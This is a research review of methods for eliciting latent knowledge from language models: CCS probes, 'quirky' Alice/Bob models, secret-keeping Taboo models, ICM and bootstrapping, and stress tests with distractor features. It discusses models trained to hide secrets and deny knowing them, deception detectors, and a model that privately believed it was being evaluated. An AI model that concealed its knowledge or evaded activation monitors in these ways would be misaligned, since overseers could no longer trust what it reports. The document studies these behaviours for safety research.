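Burns's third step assumes that the model's own belief is one of the features to be found. A commenter on the work of Farquhar and colleagues denied this for base models, which have learned only to predict text. On this view, a base model contains only simulations of the people who write text. The closest thing to its own knowledge would be an average of human opinion, before the model adjusts it for a particular speaker. The commenter would look for this average about halfway through the layers. The commenter also thought that the model might develop something more like its own view once developers train it to play a consistent assistant.

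A reader commenting on Burns's post asked why a model would represent the truth and not just the worldview of the most accurate authors. Burns agreed that in many settings a model would likely represent just that worldview. But he thought that representing the truth would sometimes improve its predictions, for example when a text lists correct answers to questions that no person can answer.

News forecasting is another example, because a model that predicts next month's news better than any expert must use information that isn't in any author's worldview. This is a good reason to doubt that models can represent only human opinions, but it doesn't show that they represent the extra information as the truth or falsehood of sentences. The objection also applies only to models of human text. The predictor in the SmartVault learns from video, so it has to represent where the diamond is whether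 or not anyone has an opinion about it.

### Quirky models

To test whether a probe recovers knowledge, researchers need a model that knows an answer but gives a different one. Burns and colleagues compared their probes' answers with the correct ones. Huben pointed out that this measures latent knowledge only if the model knows the right answer to every question.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models, with 0.4 to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another dataset, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list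 of 2,000 positive words.

The models still represented the correct answers in Bob's contexts. Probes trained on correct labels in those contexts had an average AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's contexts. The researchers could therefore test whether a probe would find this information without being trained on any labels for Bob's questions.

In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a situation in which people can check only easy answers, while the model's output is wrong on some hard ones. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe closed:

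share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling averaged 0.87. The best probe averaged 0.79, so it recovered about three-quarters of the gap.

| Probe | Training data | Share recovered |
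|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA on differences within pairs | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA on differences within pairs | All questions | 36% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

The fairest comparison is between CCS and logistic regression on contrast pairs, since both use the same kind of input. They did about equally well on sentiment, where CCS recovered 93% of the gap and logistic regression 92%. CCS was much worse at judging whether one sentence implies another, recovering 35% against logistic regression's 86%. The researchers still needed some labels to decide which side of the CCS probes meant "true".

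The last row of the table is the most damaging to Burns's plan. CCS is attractive mainly because it can train on questions that people cannot answer. But when Mallen and colleagues included such questions, together with Bob's contexts, its AUROC fell to about 0.58, possibly because the mixed data contains another truth-like feature, the answer that the named character would give. The researchers concluded that CCS and the PCA variant do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. They did not try listing several candidate features and choosing among them, so the later steps of Burns's plan remain untested.

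In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe can fit the training data by tracking either. ARC described the same ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator. Probes trained with labels on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers when the prompt mentioned Bob. CCS and PCA probes had the advantage of rarely switching, and those that did well on Alice's easy questions generally did well on Bob's hard ones too. However, fewer CCS and PCA probes did well on Alice's easy questions.

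Mallen and colleagues wanted to avoid the later layers without using Bob's labels, so they picked the earliest layer where a probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, so if the best layer reaches 0.90 on Alice's questions, they take the first layer that reaches 0.88. Middle layers generally carried the correct answer in both characters' contexts, while later ones were less predictable. This fits the base-model objection, since the commenter had expected a general opinion in the middle layers and adjustments for the speaker in the later ones. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the probe reads the model's own belief or its best summary of what informed people think.

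CCS was also sensitive to the wording of the questions. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question in a dataset used the same template. When the researchers mixed ten or more templates, CCS recovered nothing, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending all the varied prompts with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised CCS to 52%.

Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple version of ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern was for each new question. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The detector did worse on the three datasets where the models behaved similarly for both characters, which suggests that it was at least partly detecting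 a change in how the model produced its answers, and not just the name "Bob", which could in principle be enough to tell the questions apart.

The quirky models provide good evidence that average-case ELK is sometimes feasible when people can label easy questions correctly. But they are an easier case than a superhuman model would be. Fine-tuning rewarded correct answers whenever Alice appeared, which may have made the truth easier to read. Bob's errors also follow simple rules, whereas a real human simulator would have to represent how a person interprets evidence.

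### Models that keep secrets

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a "Taboo" model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, extended this work with three kinds of model. The first was an improved Taboo model, the second followed instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt, and the third gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess each model's secret using various tools.

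The most effective tools used the model's text rather than its activations. In one, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. In a related one, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation. These two approaches succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instructions and the user's gender. Tools that read activations usually improved the auditor's guesses too, but by less. They included the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into likely next words, and sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features that are easier to interpret.

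Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. Almost no method worked on the Taboo models when the auditor asked about the secret word directly. CCS has the same problem, because a probe can find only what the model represents while processing the text.

A footnote in the paper shows how artificial test models can mislead. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models almost entirely on data about their secrets, which biased the activations towards the secret and made the tools that read them look unrealistically effective. For the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

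These experiments show that people can sometimes extract a fact that a model denies knowing. They are weaker evidence on whether a probe can identify beliefs, since the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for and the researchers did not test CCS. It was also fairly easy to get the models to reveal their secrets, and the researchers acknowledge that a longer conversation might have done so without special tools. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a more resistant model that withholds only what a weaker overseer would miss, but they did not test methods that read activations.

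*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.7% accuracy at eliciting hidden answers, but its method uses the correct answer to each question to find and verify the features it then strengthens. The result therefore cannot show that anyone could use the method to recover an answer they did not already know.

### Why the worst case remains open

In all of these test beds, the researchers already knew the answers. To get around this, a commenter under Burns's post suggested applying CCS to scientific claims that are still undecided, then waiting for scientists to settle them. Success would be much stronger evidence that a probe can go beyond human opinion, but only for the models and questions tested, so it would not meet ARC's worst-case standard.

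Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one broad class of methods cannot meet that standard. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. They compare an honest model with an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would think is right. ARC's human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person.

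The proof builds on ARC's earlier point that a sufficiently capable honest model and an evaluation simulator perform equally well in training if every label is right. They differ only later, for example on code with faults too subtle for the evaluator to notice. A training method that selects models only by their behaviour, with no other criterion for choosing among the best performers, may therefore produce either one.

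Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the model describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out ARC's problem of matching different concepts. The ambiguity remains even without that problem. Their theorem does not cover CCS, which reads activations instead of rewarding behaviour. But Farquhar and colleagues had already proved that CCS's consistency requirement leaves a similar ambiguity, since many features satisfy it equally well.

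To resolve that ambiguity, a researcher has to assume something about how models store their beliefs, such as that they have few truth-like features. Experiments can make such an assumption more plausible for models like the ones tested. But ARC's breaker needs only one conceivable model that violates it, such as a network that stores every fact in its own dimension. The commenter who described that network thought it unlikely to exist, which matters for average-case ELK but not for worst-case ELK.

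## Do newer label-free methods avoid the problem?

Newer label-free methods do not reliably avoid the problem. On standard datasets, some do almost as well as training on correct labels. But when Canavan and colleagues tested a range of methods on data where another feature was more prominent than truth, most found that feature instead.

The best-known new method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses consistency to train the model itself instead of a probe. A pretrained model labels a dataset by itself, and researchers then fine-tune the model (train it further) on those labels. Wen and colleagues, including Burns, introduced ICM in June 2025.

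### Labels that predict each other

ICM labels claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" as "True" or "False". It searches for labels that are mutually predictable and logically consistent.

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can guess each label from all the others. The researcher puts the other claims and their labels into the prompt, records the probability that the model gives to the remaining label, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over the dataset:

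*P* = sum of log Pr(label | its claim and all the other labelled claims)

*P* is close to zero when the labels follow a rule that the model can recognise from examples, and very negative when they don't. Random labels therefore score badly, whereas the CCS loss can be as low for random labels as for correct ones.

Labels are also easy to predict if they are all "True". To exclude such solutions, the researchers specify which labels contradict each other. Two solutions to a maths problem cannot both be right if their final answers differ, and A cannot be better than B if B is better than A. The overall score is

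*U* = α*P* − *I*,

where *I* counts the contradictions and α sets how much predictability matters.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. The table adds invented probabilities to their example. Each contradictory pair counts twice in *I*, once in each order.

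| Labels, in order | Probability of each label, given the others | *P* | *I* | *U* if α = 1 | *U* if α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.4 | −21.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.2 | −14.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.0 | −102.2 |

With α = 1, the sensible labels in the top row score highest. Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50, at which labelling everything true would score highest in this example. But they found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

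The bottom row reverses the sensible labels. CCS cannot distinguish a set of answers from its reverse, but ICM can, because the model has learned what "harmless" and "True" mean and assigns the reversed labels a lower probability. ICM therefore doesn't need test labels to decide which group is true.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues' finding that many features satisfy logical consistency. It is only a partial answer because it excludes arbitrary labels but not a rule such as "True if the professor agrees", which is also easy to infer from examples. Whether ICM finds that rule or the truth depends on which the model infers more easily from the prompt.

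### The search

Trying every combination of labels is impossible, since 2,560 claims have 2²⁵⁶⁰ of them. ICM instead uses a procedure inspired by simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
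3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U* by an amount *d*, keep it with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls during the search.

The search accepts a drop of 5 points about 61% of the time at a temperature of 10, but less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1.

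The search usually took two to four steps per claim. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps could correct them.

### Results with correct and human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on labels from different sources. The models judged solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), answers to TruthfulQA questions, and pairs of assistant replies (Alpaca). The table gives their accuracy in percent.

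| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

Each human training label for Alpaca came from one annotator, while the test answers were the majority view of four. ICM therefore beat training on individual annotators' judgements, not on a careful consensus. ICM was also 10 to 28 points more accurate than CCS, but it changes the whole model while CCS only trains a linear probe, so the difference does not show which criterion is better.

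Wen and colleagues tested whether the models' tolerance of wrong labels could explain the results. They added random errors to correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as ICM's, and these worked substantially worse. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task, so that even the wrong ones follow a pattern the model recognises.

ICM cannot elicit a concept that is not already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. This is reasonable, since nothing in the prompt revealed the preference, but it means people using ICM have little control over which concept it finds.

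A commenter on Wen and colleagues' announcement saw the same thing while replicating the method and regularly asking the model to explain its labels. On TruthfulQA, the model described one group as factually correct and the other as myths and misconceptions. On everyday moral dilemmas, it described one group as restraint or self-care and the other as assertive, duty-bound action. A model's explanation of its own labels may be inaccurate, but the second division isn't what someone looking for the morally right answer would want.

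### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a general assistant. They labelled pairs of replies with ICM, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train a pretrained model with reinforcement learning. The first version of the paper used Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a revised version used the larger Claude 4 Sonnet.

Conversations with an assistant can be thousands of tokens long, so the labelled examples would not all fit into one prompt. Wen and colleagues therefore developed a variant that splits the dataset into parts. For each part, it fine-tunes a model on the labels for the other parts, uses that model to relabel the part, and resolves contradictions in favour of the most confident answer.

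On average, the assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet matched one trained the same way but with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The judge was a production-grade reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so the result shows that the assistant met an existing standard. It doesn't show whether the assistant was honest about things people cannot check.

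When each was trained on 5,000 pairs of replies, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model that used ICM labels was less accurate on average than the one that used human labels. On two difficult test sets, most reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on human labels reached 66%. But 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM were more useful than 512 pairs labelled by people, which matters when good human labels are scarce.

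Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles an assistant should follow, let ICM label which replies follow them better, and then check that the model has understood the principles as intended. That check becomes difficult again when people cannot judge the replies.

### A cheaper method does about as well

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) tested which parts of ICM were responsible for its success. The first test used few-shot prompting, which puts a few labelled examples in the prompt before the real question. Even with random labels, this closed 53–93% of the gap between accuracy with no examples and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples, depending on the dataset. Random labels contain no information about the answers, but the examples make the task and the expected format clearer.

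*Bootstrapped* few-shot prompting improves on this by reusing the model's own answers. The model first labels some claims without examples. The researchers put eight of these labeled claims, half "True" and half "False", into a prompt and have the model label new claims. They then put up to 128 of the new labels into the next prompt. When they removed contradictions after each round, this method closed 83–100% of the gap. In a similar comparison using fine-tuning, it closed 91–99%.

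Bootstrapping never calculates mutual predictability, although choosing each label based on earlier ones probably increases it. It also needs much less computation than ICM. ICM has to run the model on every labelled claim each time it considers a change, so labelling *n* claims takes at least about *n*²/2 runs, or 500,000 for 1,000 claims. With a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end processors, ICM took hours to label 256 claims, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

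Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce some of ICM's results. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. Someone without correct labels would not have known when to stop. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems.

The TruthfulQA experiments were also flawed because their logical consistency rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their *correct* labels were the same. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are four of the proposed answers to a question about the largest European city that does not host a national government. All four are wrong, so the rule allowed only "all true" or "all false". Labeling London false, because it is a capital, is then enough to label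 Saint Petersburg correctly, even if the model has no information about Saint Petersburg. ICM's 90.9% on this dataset and the scores of the simpler methods that used the same rule are therefore not fully label-free.

The methods' success also depended on the amount of data. With about 2,000 training examples, the simpler methods nearly matched training on correct labels. With about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points of accuracy, while the label-free methods gained less, did not improve, or fell to nearly 50%. Shrivastava and colleagues think that long training with correct labels teaches the model something new, which elicitation cannot do. They did not test ICM at this scale.

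They also trained linear probes using mutual predictability as the criterion, and these did about as well as CCS. They explain that in this setting, both methods look for a direction that separates two groups by a wide margin. On these datasets, that direction was often close to the best one that could be found with labels. ICM is therefore more similar to CCS than the large gap in their published results suggests, which gives more reason to expect it to fail in similar ways.

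### When another feature competes with truth

The datasets in these experiments had roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, every claim had a definite answer, and no other feature was more prominent than the right answer. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, built datasets that lacked each of these advantages. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained.

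Their methods included bootstrapped prompting, CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe trained with correct labels on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used probes from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems, and for the purely unsupervised probes they chose the better of the two directions. Both choices gave the probes help from labels that a real user would not have.

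Canavan and colleagues gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each maths problem. To create a competing feature, they added a sentence saying that a professor had endorsed one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution instead had extra punctuation, and within 2 when it was in a different tense. The researchers attribute this to the professor's opinion being more prominent in the model than punctuation or tense. Cluster normalization, which had helped with distractions in 2024, did not appreciably change the effect of the professor's opinion on CCS or PCA.

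This experiment used a planted distraction, but the next ones used features already present in the text. LIAR is a set of political statements labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated in the dataset. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched its political leaning better than its accuracy, as they should. But the answers still matched political leaning better when the question was whether the statement was factually correct, for every method except combinations of many PCA probes.

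The 8-billion-parameter model may not have known whether many of these statements were true, which would make the test unnecessarily hard. But in that case, a method for eliciting knowledge should produce uncertain answers rather than answers to a different question.

The methods failed in a similar way on news-site comments, which take no specialised knowledge to judge. Canavan and colleagues asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, but most methods' answers matched the comment's toxicity at least as well as its explicitness. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception, while the PCA combinations that had avoided political leaning failed. No method avoided the more prominent feature in both datasets, so a user could not have known in advance which one to trust.

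### Unbalanced training data

Balanced data is often unavailable. Someone who wants to detect malicious code, for example, will mostly have harmless code to train on. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the maths data. Compared with training on balanced data, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but about as well or better when all of them were incorrect.

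Centring should remove the difference between true and false statements in both cases, as it would with film reviews that are all positive. The researchers call the good results surprising and don't explain them. Wrong solutions may vary more in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave some variation related to truth after the averages are subtracted. Users who cannot check the solutions would not know which situation they were in.

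Canavan and colleagues also used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. Label-free methods did poorly even when half the training sequences were safe, partly because features such as the length of the answer stood out more. When 99% or all of the sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model.

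That is an impressive result for a probe trained only on comparisons between numbers, although the probe had the advantage of not using the unbalanced data. On the 8-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. Training on easy labels may work better with more capable models, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

### Questions without a factual answer

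A good method should also be unsure when there is nothing to know. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. They wanted correct solutions to get high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions scores in between. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores),

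where Var is the variance and the two kinds of claim make up equal shares of the total. The result is 1 if every opinion gets the same score, equal to the average maths score. It is 0.5 if the scores for maths and opinions are spread in the same way.

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Their predictions were therefore about as confident on political opinions as on arithmetic, or more so. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

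CCS failed differently, by separating maths claims from political opinions. Suppose the scores for each group have a variance of 1, but the maths scores average 3 and the opinion scores average −3. The difference between the averages raises the total variance from 1 to 10, so relative confidence is only 0.5/10 = 0.05. The researchers acknowledge that mixing such different texts is unrealistic and makes this failure more likely. Overconfidence about opinions is more worrying, because a user might easily mistake it for knowledge.

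### Combining many probes

Canavan and colleagues hoped that a combination of many probes might find the right feature even when a single probe finds the wrong one. They combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the main PCA directions, and tried two ways of weighting them.

Consensus weighting adds the probes one by one. If a probe agrees with the current combination on more than half the training examples, it gets a weight of 1. Otherwise it gets −1, which reverses its answers. This needs no labels, but it favours whatever most of the probes have in common, which may not be truth.

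The alternative gives more weight to probes that do well on easy labelled examples. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance. The researchers also trained single probes with the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the easy ones, hoping the easy labels would exclude irrelevant features.

These combinations sometimes helped. Combining PCA probes was the only method that avoided political leaning in the LIAR data. But no combination worked reliably across the datasets, and even easy labels did not fix overconfidence. Easy labels can exclude a feature only if it gives wrong answers to the easy questions, and a question that compares two numbers can't show whether a probe will follow a professor's opinion or a politician's party.

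### Easy labels and weak labels

Researchers can also use whatever supervision people can still give. Besides easy-to-hard training, they can use weak-to-strong training, which draws out a stronger model's abilities using unreliable labels. After CCS, Burns worked on this approach at OpenAI and was the lead author of a 2023 paper on it. Wen and colleagues describe label-free training as a special case of weak-to-strong training in which researchers ignore the weak labels.

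Whether it is wise to ignore human labels depends on how good they are. In Wen and colleagues' blog-post task, people's labels for the training examples were right only 53.8% of the time, so ignoring them lost almost nothing. On maths and code, Anthropic's human labels produced a better assistant than ICM did. Labels can also specify what people want, which consistency cannot. For example, a few labelled poems might have been enough to reveal the preference for the sun.

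A strong model trained on weak labels may learn its supervisor's mistakes. Labels on easy examples avoid most of those mistakes, but they leave ARC's original ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator. In a discussion of Shrivastava and colleagues' results, someone who appears to be one of the researchers wrote that training on easy examples doesn't work well when the hard ones differ enough from them.

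The stress tests do not show which approach is best. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself, any method that fine-tunes the model, or any weak-to-strong method. They also did not test a model that deliberately hides what it knows. They note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to those of the label-free techniques, which is a reason to suspect that the two groups share some weaknesses.

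### Reading activations at the end of 2026

Researchers now also use activations to audit advanced models, without relying on a single direction for truth. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring their text may miss problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop and use methods that monitor activations directly.

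*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The method needs no labels, and it helped reveal cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. But training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

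## What did the shared framing do to how the work was received?

The phrase "latent knowledge" linked CCS to a goal that AI safety researchers already cared about and gave them a demanding standard to test it against. It also led some of them to treat a method that had answered easy questions as progress on ARC's problem. The evidence comes mostly from blog posts, forum comments and a podcast, so it reflects the views of people who follow AI safety. Other machine-learning researchers may have read the paper differently.

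### Early enthusiasm

Huben, the blogger who later doubted that models have only a few truth-like features, first reviewed the paper enthusiastically in December 2022. Huben thought solving ELK would be a far greater achievement than any other in AI safety, because people could ask a model whether it was planning to kill them. Huben also thought a CCS probe would most naturally divide statements into those the model believed and those it didn't, which in theory would solve ELK. Huben cared little about CCS's 4-point lead over calibrated zero-shot answering, and liked the method because it was so different from others.

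A commenter replied that asking about plans would miss any harm the model never thought about, just as people step on insects without meaning to.

Huben's second post, *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, suggested that CCS might find some stranger feature that also flips under negation. Burns replied by email that in practice the method seemed to work and didn't seem to find such features. This satisfied Huben, who still considered CCS's usefulness an open question. The reply was fair for datasets where the probes were accurate, but it could not show what they would find on other datasets.

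According to a long review in the comments under Burns's companion post, OpenAI's alignment team was also very enthusiastic, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, called the paper "Very Dignified Work!" By the end of February 2023, other forum users had posted a list of possible extensions and a theoretical framework for finding a model's concepts by their "shape". When Farquhar and colleagues announced their critique, a commenter wrote that people had often described CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in practical alignment research. The commenter also reported knowing dozens of people who had wanted to start working on it. This is one person's impression, and it is unclear how many of those people did so.

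In an April 2024 podcast interview with Varma, Filan recalled telling Scott Emmons that CCS was "the best stuff since sliced bread". By Filan's account, this annoyed Emmons enough to write the post showing that PCA did almost as well. Filan liked the general strategy of adding consistency requirements until only the model's beliefs satisfied them all, but had not expected CCS itself to work.

The introduction to the same episode describes CCS as a fairly simple method, announced in 2022, for extracting a language model's "true beliefs" on any topic, and then raises the question of whether it does this. Burns had claimed much less, and his companion post listed several things the paper did not show, including that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, that CCS could recover superhuman knowledge, and that it was ready for real applications. He wrote the post for alignment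 researchers, so the people most likely to connect CCS with ARC's problem had access to these caveats. Someone who read only the paper would not have seen the warning that CCS might find what a person would say.

### The deception detector

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use CCS before they criticised it. They wanted to build a deception detector that would compare what an AI agent knew, according to CCS, with what the agent said. If the probe gave "The diamond is safe" a probability of 0.05 and the agent said it was true, the detector would report a possible lie.

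They especially liked that CCS needed no labels. Anyone who tries to label a model's knowledge can easily confuse what they know themselves, what they think the model knows and what it actually knows. (They later added that labels are probably workable in many average-case situations.)

Such a detector is reliable only to the extent that the probe tracks knowledge. If the probe instead tracked the opinion of Alice, a character in the text, the detector would flag an agent as dishonest for honestly disagreeing with her and miss one that knowingly repeated her mistake.

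After spending a lot of time on the project, the team was no longer optimistic. In announcing their results, they gave probabilities based on a poll of five of the six authors.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| CCS will not directly help to implement alignment strategies | Over 95% |
| The wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency will not directly help either | 70% |
| CCS can find the beliefs of other people or characters | About 90–95%, with one author at 75% |

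The last figure is surprisingly high given the experiment behind it. The team wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to find CCS probes whose answers matched those beliefs. Most of the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate instead. They became less confident in their hypothesis but still thought it was probably right.

All three numbers are judgements by people who had just written a critical paper, and the first two concern only direct usefulness. The 70% estimate left a lot of room for better methods. Evidence since then has mostly supported their caution. In 2026, Anthropic reported that most purely unsupervised elicitation methods are likely to face the same set of challenges.

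The team said their views on ARC's problem had basically returned to what they were before CCS. They thought a full solution was somewhere between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", and mostly agreed that partial solutions were "hard but possible".

Varma was more hopeful about methods that also use labels. In the interview with Filan, he said that researchers could combine consistency checks with labels wherever they know the answers, and collect better labels whenever they catch a probe failing. He expected this to work fairly well up to some point, since the probes would rarely have to generalize far. But he was more pessimistic about consistency checks for more powerful models, because those models would simulate more characters whose beliefs pass the same checks.

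### Credit and correction

The long review under Burns's post dates from around January 2024, when forum users were reassessing posts from 2022. The reviewer had done very little work on linear probes and relied mainly on other people's results. The reviewer had expected CCS to fail and gave Burns significant credit for trying it when others were sceptical. The success of CCS was a major reason the reviewer came to favour trying the simplest method first, even if it seems doomed, because the way it fails may be informative.

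The reviewer also thought that the paper somewhat overstated its results and that CCS in its original form no longer looked particularly promising. The main corrections were that the contrast pairs seemed to matter more than the consistency loss, and that using test labels to decide which side meant "true" weakened the claim to use no labels. The reviewer repeated Levinstein and Herrmann's original, overly broad claim about centring.

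The reviewer guessed that linear probes would not solve the worst case of ELK, because language models probably have no single direction for truth. The reviewer thought experiments were needed to find out how closely a direction can match truth in the average case.

A commenter replied that many people had "dramatically overrated the empirical results", and that they had misunderstood what the researchers did and why the method worked, and expected it to succeed in many cases where it doesn't. The commenter liked Burns's conceptual ideas but believed they had spread much further because of this mistaken impression.

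Another commenter guessed at three reasons why CCS had spread so widely:

- It came out soon after ARC's report, when ELK was new and exciting.
- It seemed to belong to interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which was arguably the leading area of alignment research at the time.
- It expressed truth mathematically and explained the idea clearly, which appealed to people who hoped that the study of human rationality would also help with alignment.

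A further reply disputed the second reason, because training a probe to separate true from false doesn't necessarily help anyone understand the model. A separate reply to the original complaint accepted that people had overrated CCS, but argued that they had overrated it no more than other work that became popular in the same community. The original commenter agreed, but thought the misconceptions about CCS had done more lasting damage, probably because the ideas behind it held up.

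Nobody has tested these explanations, and all three factors were present at once. The first is plausible because ARC's contest had drawn 197 proposals, so many people had already thought about the problem when CCS appeared. But some of the enthusiasm would probably have existed anyway. One commenter recalled that the CCS loss had "some mystique" and that most of their hope came from writing the properties of truth into it, an idea that is appealing whether or not one has heard of ARC.

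### A purpose and a standard

Without the connection to ARC's problem, CCS might have looked like a small improvement on zero-shot answering, tested on models that were already fairly old. The connection helped readers see why avoiding labels mattered.

The connection also gave critics something to test besides accuracy. ARC had already argued that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, so Farquhar and colleagues asked whether CCS offered any reason for optimism that ARC's report had not already considered. They found no conceptual reason. They proposed that anyone who claims to have found a model's knowledge should show that the feature does not also match some property unrelated to knowledge, and that it is specific to what this agent knows rather than what any well-informed character would say. They considered this standard easier than ARC's worst case, but still hard to meet.

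High accuracy on labelled questions cannot meet the second requirement, because a simulated expert's answers may match the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues saw this as a central disagreement with Burns and colleagues. They thought Burns and colleagues had given no evidence that the features CCS recovered included the model's own knowledge.

People have applied a similar standard to later work. When someone asked whether a newer method for tasks without correct labels was "an ELK thing", a commenter said it was at least related to the average-case problem. The commenter added that their excitement would depend on whether the method still worked when an AI knew what people wanted to hear but believed something else.

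The disadvantage of the shared vocabulary is that the same words can describe both the goal and the result. ARC's problem is about questions people cannot answer, but the CCS paper measured accuracy only on questions people had already answered. A title about classifying answers from unlabelled activations would have made this difference easier to see than one about discovering latent knowledge. Huben's first review shows how easily a reader could take a probe that separates true from false statements to be a solution to ELK.

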